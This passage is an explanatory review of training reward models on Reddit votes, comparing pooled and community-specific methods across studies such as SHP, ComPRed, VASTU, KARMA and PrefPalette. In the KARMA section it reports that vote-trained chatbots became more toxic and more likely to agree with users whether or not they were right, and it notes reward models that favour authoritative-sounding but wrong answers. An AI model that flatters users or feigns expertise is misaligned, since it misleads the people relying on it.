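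The team also built a reward model that estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that the answer's value depends on hidden context, meaning information missing from the model's input. By this measure, hidden context accounted for 11% of the variation in rewards when the model was trained on helpfulness pairs, 23% on harmlessness pairs, and 47% on both. A developer could use the same method to look for questions on which SHP's forums disagree, but it would find only disagreements that appear in both forums' votes.

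## Experiments with pooled and community-specific training

If the calculations about pooling are right, a single reward model should do worst when a small forum's votes conflict with a larger forum's and the question doesn't show which forum it came from. Researchers have tried giving models the community's name, training a separate model for each community, and describing the community in a prompt. Most gains over pooled training are only a point or two. But the experiments leave out many answers on which forums disagree most, so the small gains are weak evidence that pooling does little harm.

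### A pooled model on seven forums

Stanford's team split SHP by post, so the test questions come from threads that are not in the training data. Their pooled model's accuracy differs by up to 15 points between subreddits. Gerard and Volkova report how the larger SteamSHP model, also trained on all of SHP, performed on seven of the subreddits.

| Forum | Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskCulinary | 45,710 | 72% |
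| r/AskBaking | 44,007 | 65% |
| r/ChangeMyView | 38,173 | 68% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 29,382 | 72% |
| r/AskHR | 8,295 | 75% |
| r/AskHistorians | 3,264 | 74% |
| r/AskSocialScience | 2,706 | 80% |

The model did best on the three forums with the fewest pairs, which suggests that it did not apply the standards of the two cooking forums to all the others. The topic of a question, such as severance pay or medieval taxation, usually indicates what kind of forum it came from, so the model can learn what readers there like.

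These figures still can't show how much pooling hurts prediction, because some forums' votes are easier to predict than others. Stanford's team notes that models predict strong preferences more easily than weak ones, so models trained by any method will score well on a forum where the better answer usually wins by a wide margin. A fairer test would compare the pooled model with one trained on r/AskHistorians alone, but neither team reports that comparison.

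Long answers are also missing from Stanford's accuracy figures. The team limited each input to 512 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 380 words. They advise shortening the question to fit, but never the answers, and skipping any example that is still too long. An r/AskHistorians answer as long as an undergraduate essay exceeds the limit by itself, so a model trained this way learns the forum's tastes from its shorter answers.

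Stanford warns that a model trained on cooking votes will do poorly on car questions, but gives no figures. The poor performance could come from different standards or from unfamiliar vocabulary.

### Adding the community's name

The simplest remedy for pooling is to put the subreddit's name in the reward model's input. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ComPRed, a dataset they built for the purpose, with 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. They chose subreddits that share a subject but differ in values or rules, whereas SHP's were chosen because they value helpful answers. They grouped the subreddits into science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. They used SHP's timing rule, required the preferred answer to have at least twice the other's score, and took at most five pairs from each thread.

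The history group has 28,645 training pairs from five subreddits. More than half come from r/history (15,022) and about a fifth from r/AskHistorians (5,642). The rest come from r/genealogy, r/badhistory and r/ancientrome. In the test set, 274 r/AskHistorians questions produced only 148 pairs, while 199 r/history questions produced 344. Heavy moderator removal would produce this pattern, but other causes are possible.

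Two of the team's filters probably make the history forums look more alike than they are. One discards comments that contain web addresses, which excludes answers that link to their sources. The other discards pairs in which one answer has more than five times as many sentences as the other, which excludes most comparisons between an essay and a one-line reply.

The team then trained two reward models for each group, both starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. Only one had the subreddit's name in its input, placed before the question.

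| Group | Test pairs | Accuracy without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4,263 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 6,005 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 6,431 | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 714 | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 18,412 | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The gain in history is about 8 pairs out of 714, which could easily be luck. The gain in gender and sexuality is about 220 pairs out of 18,412, so it is more likely to be real. Both gains are far smaller than the one in the invented example of the Troubles, where separate models raised accuracy from 64% to 72%. Either these communities agree about most pairs, or the models can often distinguish the communities without a label.

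*VASTU* supports the same conclusion. It trained the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 to predict whether a comment would be among its community's most upvoted. Adding the community's name and description raised the AUC, the chance of ranking a popular comment above an unpopular one, from 0.65 to 0.66. Also including the comment being answered raised it to 0.71, a gain several times as large.

### Labels and what a chatbot writes

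A label that barely improves predictions could still change what a language model writes. To test this, Kumar and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In place of a learned reward, DPO uses

$$r(c,x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid c, x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c, x)}$$

where *c* is the community's name, *x* the question and *y* the answer. The numerator is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and the denominator is the probability from a frozen earlier version. The constant λ, which was 0.1 here, limits how far the two drift apart. Putting this reward into the usual Bradley–Terry loss makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

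The team trained one model with community names and one without. They then gave GPT-4 the subreddit's name and both models' answers, and had it pick the answer likely to get more upvotes there. The model trained with community names won 62.3% of comparisons in history, 59.7% in politics, 56.7% in finance, 55.6% in science, and 55.0% in gender and sexuality.

Another comparison makes the history result less impressive. Both models also competed against a simpler one trained only to imitate preferred answers. The unlabeled model won 62.9% of those contests and the labeled model 64.5%. If GPT-4's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, the labeled model's odds against the simpler one would be about 1.65 × 1.69 ≈ 2.8, and it would have won about 74%. The label clearly changed the answers in a way GPT-4 preferred in direct comparisons, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

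Using the wrong subreddit label made answers worse. When the team replaced the correct label with a random one from the same group, the answers won 43.8% of comparisons with correctly labeled answers in history and 41.2% in politics. A random choice among five history subreddits should sometimes pick the correct one, so answers with a wrong label may have done slightly worse than this.

GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of what r/AskHistorians readers want, so the team also hired human raters. Three raters judged 30 questions for nearly every one of eight subreddits, including r/history and r/AskHistorians. Across all eight, they preferred the labeled model's answers 46.5% of the time and the unlabeled model's 37.1%, and the rest were ties. Results were mixed for the history forums, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the history dataset or the language model was too small.

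The raters may also have been poorly suited to the task. They were Reddit users, but only 58% had visited the subreddit they were judging at least occasionally. The others browsed it for five to ten minutes beforehand. The instructions also told raters to treat factual errors as minor. That makes sense for predicting upvotes in most subreddits, but r/AskHistorians moderators remove answers for such errors, which is partly why people read it.

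The team expected labels to help less when the subreddit could already be guessed from the question. They trained a classifier to make this guess, and its F1 score was 98% for r/genealogy, 73% for r/history and 68% for r/AskHistorians. The labeled model's advantage shrank as the classifier became more confident in the right subreddit, but the effect was very small. The team estimated that raising the classifier's probability for the right subreddit from 1% to 100% would lower a 58% chance of winning to about 55%. Redundant labels therefore explain only a little of why the labeled model so often lost.

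Adding a label can also improve predictions of votes while making the resulting chatbot worse. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit communities to predict whether a comment's score would reach at least 40% of the score of the comment above it. Adding the subreddit's name and the time of posting raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.772.

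They then used both versions to train two small language models, Falcon 1B and Pythia 1B. Training without the extra information lowered Falcon's toxicity score from 0.058 to 0.041, while training with it raised the score to 0.100. Falcon also became more likely to agree with users whether or not they were right. For Pythia, the extra information led to worse scores for humor and social bias but better ones for toxicity and agreement.

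Scott and Roberts call this shortcut learning. A reward model given a comment's subreddit and posting hour can predict its score partly from how generous voters there usually are, which doesn't help it judge a chatbot's reply. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the subreddit label, because they added the posting time along with it, and two small models are a narrow basis for a general rule. The result is still a reason to test a labeled reward model on the answers it helps produce, and not only on held-out votes.

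Scott and Roberts also found that even with the unlabeled reward model, training on ordinary chat prompts made all six language models worse at resisting common misconceptions, while their general knowledge barely changed. They conclude that votes themselves reward inaccuracy. But when they trained on Reddit conversations instead, the three Pythia models improved on the same test, so the effect depends on more than the reward model.

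### Separate models for separate communities

A developer can also avoid pooling by training one model per community. *VASTU* is the clearest test of this. It uses 75,000 comments from 15 communities, including r/AskHistorians and r/AskScience, in five groups: gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. For each community, the researchers took up to 2,500 comments from the top 5% by score and an equal number from below the 70th percentile, and trained models to tell the two sets apart.

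For the best model, ModernBERT, separate training raised the AUC by only 0.01, while the separate models' results varied by about 0.04 from one community to another. But the pooled model learned from about 60,000 comments, while each separate model learned from only about 4,000. The pooled model evidently learned too little about good writing in general from the other 56,000 comments to offset the effect of learning other communities' tastes.

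This near-tie seems hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that first-person words had opposite effects in different groups of forums. When the researchers measured how much each feature contributed to a model's predictions, these words contributed +0.098 on average in the advice forums, −0.070 in the science forums, and −0.066 in the group that includes r/AskHistorians.

Both results can hold if the pooled model takes a comment's topic into account. Suppose comments with "I" have a 60% chance of a high score in advice forums and a 40% chance in science forums, and comments without it have the reverse. These patterns cancel out in the pooled data, so a model that uses only pronouns would predict a 50% chance for every comment. A model that also uses topic words such as "landlord" or "photon" can learn both patterns. ModernBERT can do this much better than the simple statistical model,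 which lost more from pooling.

A pooled model would find it harder to learn separate standards for two forums on the same subject. *VASTU* includes r/AskHistorians but not r/history, so its pooled model never had to learn two standards for the same history question. r/science and r/AskScience overlap more in subject, but they also share some rules.

The study's data also understate how far communities differ. The researchers excluded comments that moderators had removed, so the only anecdotes that count against first-person language in r/AskScience are those that moderators missed or tolerated. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, so they can't reflect later changes to the forums' rules or AI-written answers. The study also compares comments from different threads, whereas a reward model compares answers to the same question.

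*PrefPalette* takes a middle course between pooled and community-specific training, using one architecture that weighs the same traits differently in each context. It uses 19 traits, including nine stylistic ones, such as humor and directness, and ten broad human values, such as tradition and security. A large language model rewrote comments to have more or less of each trait, and small models learned to detect the difference. The preference model then combined these detectors' output with its own encoding of the question and answer, giving each trait a weight that depends on both.

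The table shows how often four methods picked the higher-scoring comment.

| Method | r/AskHistorians | Average of 45 subreddits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with no training on the votes | 66.8% | 57.9% |
| Standard reward model | 89.0% | 80.9% |
| Reward model with posting times | 90.5% | 83.7% |
| *PrefPalette* | 91.6% | 84.9% |

On average, adding posting times improved the standard model by 2.8 points, and adding the 19 traits improved it by only 1.2 more. Posting time was therefore a better predictor of a comment's score than all the traits together, which shows that these models predict popularity and not quality alone.

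The 91.6% accuracy for r/AskHistorians is also much higher than SteamSHP's 74%, but most of the gap may come from differences in how the two studies drew their test pairs. The researchers trained the models on data from 2022. On comments from January 2023, average accuracy fell sharply, to 69.3% for *PrefPalette* and 56.2% for the standard reward model. A forum's standards rarely change that much in a month, so the models had probably learned passing topics and jokes along with lasting preferences.

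The trait weights need similar caution. Of all the communities, r/AskHistorians gave the most weight to length, which fits its rules. But the correlation between length and votes there was only 0.12, so length alone accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in votes. A developer who made answers longer because of this weight would gain very little.

### Prompting a model that hasn't seen the votes

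*VASTU* tested whether GPT-4o could predict which comments would be among a community's most upvoted without further training on that community's votes. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.58 when given only the comment and 0.62 when also given the community's description and the preceding comment, while guessing would give 0.5. Prompting it to reason step by step didn't help, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, did worse.

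With a basic prompt, these models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had upvoted most. To find out why, the researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes, ten from each community. The model often rejected short comments as low-effort, and it penalized casual swearing that members didn't mind.

GPT-4o made a different kind of mistake in science and question forums, which the researchers call an "evidence bar mismatch." Its standard of evidence was sometimes stricter than the community's and sometimes looser. On r/AskHistorians, it favored comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or missed a distinction that experts would expect. This error is especially important for chatbot developers because a reward model that makes it will teach a chatbot to sound like a historian without checking its claims as a historian would.

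OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may do better. But moderators had removed the worst answers before anyone collected the data, so the comments GPT-4o misjudged had survived moderation on a strict forum. It might do worse on unmoderated answers.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on a much wider range of communities. It has 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits, posted between December 2020 and September 2025. Each model read a profile of the community and then had to pick the answer its members liked best. GPT-4o wrote the profiles from the community's most upvoted posts and the thread's top comments. With about four options per question, random guessing would score about 25%. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 40%, and GPT-4o scored 39%.

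Models were less accurate for small communities than for popular ones, presumably because they were trained on less text from the small ones. They did better when Lin and Wei replaced the community's profile, a summary such as "members value rigor," with actual conversations from the community. A few real threads evidently show details that such a summary omits.

The models were much better at identifying communities. Given a question, its answers and the distribution of votes, GPT-4o picked the right community from a list 84% of the time. The wording of a question may be enough to identify its community, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o could tell which answers the community's readers preferred.

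The highest achievable score on the first task is unclear. Lin and Wei measured preference by votes without correcting for the order of posting, so some answers may have won simply because they were posted early. A model with perfect knowledge of the community's tastes would get those questions wrong. The benchmark also shows only which of the surviving answers readers liked. Lin and Wei suggest adding moderation logs and evidence of rule-following, which would help show which answers the community rejected.

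### Learning from typical answers

Many communities have no preference pairs for training a reward model. The density method of Gerard and Volkova can do without them because it rates an answer by its resemblance to answers the community has already accepted on similar questions:

$$D(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{|B(x)|} \sum_{b \in B(x)} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert E(a) - E(b) \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

*E* turns an answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, *B*(*x*) is the set of answers to the 150 most similar earlier questions, and *h* sets how quickly resemblance fades with distance. Suppose only three earlier answers explain why ice floats. If a new answer is at distances of 0.5*h*, *h* and *h* from them, the three terms are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.61, and its density is 0.70. An answer at distances of *h*, 2*h* and 2*h* has a density of 0.29, so the method ranks the first answer higher.

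When Gerard and Volkova tested this on SHP, they built the collection from both the preferred and the rejected answers, without labeling them. Density therefore measures how typical an answer is, not how popular. It can predict votes only if readers tend to upvote typical answers.

The team compared this local density with a global version that measures resemblance to 1,000 random answers from the same subreddit, whatever the question.

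| Forum | Global density | Local density |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 60% | 72% |
| r/AskHR | 68% | 71% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 49% | 65% |
| r/AskSocialScience | 59% | 64% |
| r/ChangeMyView | 57% | 61% |
| r/AskBaking | 53% | 60% |
| r/AskCulinary | 51% | 57% |

Gerard and Volkova take the success of local density as evidence that accepted answers encode a community's norms, but a simpler explanation is that the method detects whether an answer is on topic. Answers about lightsabers resemble one another, so an off-topic reply will have a low density and probably a low score. That would explain why local density did so much better than global density on r/AskScienceFiction. In SHP's raspberry example, the method could reject the comment about stains on a dress without using any information about r/AskCulinary's standards.

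The r/AskHR result is harder to explain by topic. Resemblance to random answers worked almost as well as resemblance to answers on the same subject, which suggests that readers of the forum reward a general style. The evidence for r/AskHistorians is too weak to decide, because the global figure has a margin of error of 9 points.

The researchers give another argument that local density captures community norms. Local density was more accurate when one answer had beaten the other by a wider margin. This trend was clear in four of the seven forums, but not in r/AskHistorians. They reason that if the method merely favored certain answers regardless of context, its accuracy wouldn't rise with the strength of the community's agreement. But readers also agree most strongly about answers that miss the question, so a detector of off-topic answers would show the same trend. A better test would be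 to delete the sources from a good history answer and see whether its density falls.

The method can also misjudge whether a reply is on topic. In one of the team's examples, from an eating disorder community, someone argued that buying the weight-loss drug semaglutide from pharmacies that mix their own isn't necessarily unsafe. The method ranked a machine-written reply that made a general statement about low-carbohydrate diets above another that was muddled but about pharmacies. Neither reply resembled anything the community had accepted, so the difference in density was mostly noise.

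The team still got useful results when they trained language models on pairs ranked by density. In eating disorder communities and a Russian-language forum about war, AI judges preferred these models in 54% to 58% of comparisons with models that had only imitated community posts. The gain is modest, but the training required no labeled preference pairs and relied instead on signs of acceptance such as upvotes, replies and reposts. Gerard and Volkova don't recommend the method for small, polarized or harmful communities, or as a general way of training chatbots.

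### Choosing a community for the user

Every method that tailors answers to a community requires a choice of community. On Reddit, the person asking makes that choice by posting in r/AskHistorians or r/history. Asking a chatbot about the Troubles doesn't specify a community, so the developer, the user or another program must choose one.

The choice can affect much more than tone. In one of Kumar and colleagues' test questions, a member of r/Conservative asked for reliable news sources. The unlabeled model recommended CNN, the New York Times and the BBC, among others. The model with the r/Conservative label recommended Reason, National Review, Bloomberg and Fox News. All three raters thought the subreddit would prefer the second list, and they were probably right. But if a chatbot guessed that a user was conservative and applied the label without asking, that guess would determine which news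 sources it recommended.

A program could infer the community from the question, but this works best on questions that a pooled model already handles, such as those about raspberries, which clearly belong on a cooking forum. On history questions, the classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained had the most trouble with r/AskHistorians and r/history, whose rules differ sharply. They suggest sending questions with an obvious community to a large general model and using labeled models for the rest, though someone would still have to decide which label each remaining question should get.

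*VASTU* suggests letting users switch between small models, for example a science-focused one for news and a supportive one for health. This respects users' wishes, but most have never read the rules of r/AskHistorians and couldn't say whether they want its standard. Many would keep the default, which the developer sets.

Members of the same community also disagree with one another. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that vote totals hide these differences, and that a model trained on the totals may reinforce stereotypes or leave out dissenting members. Gerard and Volkova add that moderators and active members contribute a great deal to the record, while people who only read or who have left contribute nothing.

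Finally, a community label can give users only the part of the community's standard that appears in the training data. Someone who selects r/AskHistorians would expect its insistence on depth and evidence, but moderators remove answers that lack them, so a model trained on the remaining answers may have learned only which of two acceptable answers readers liked better.
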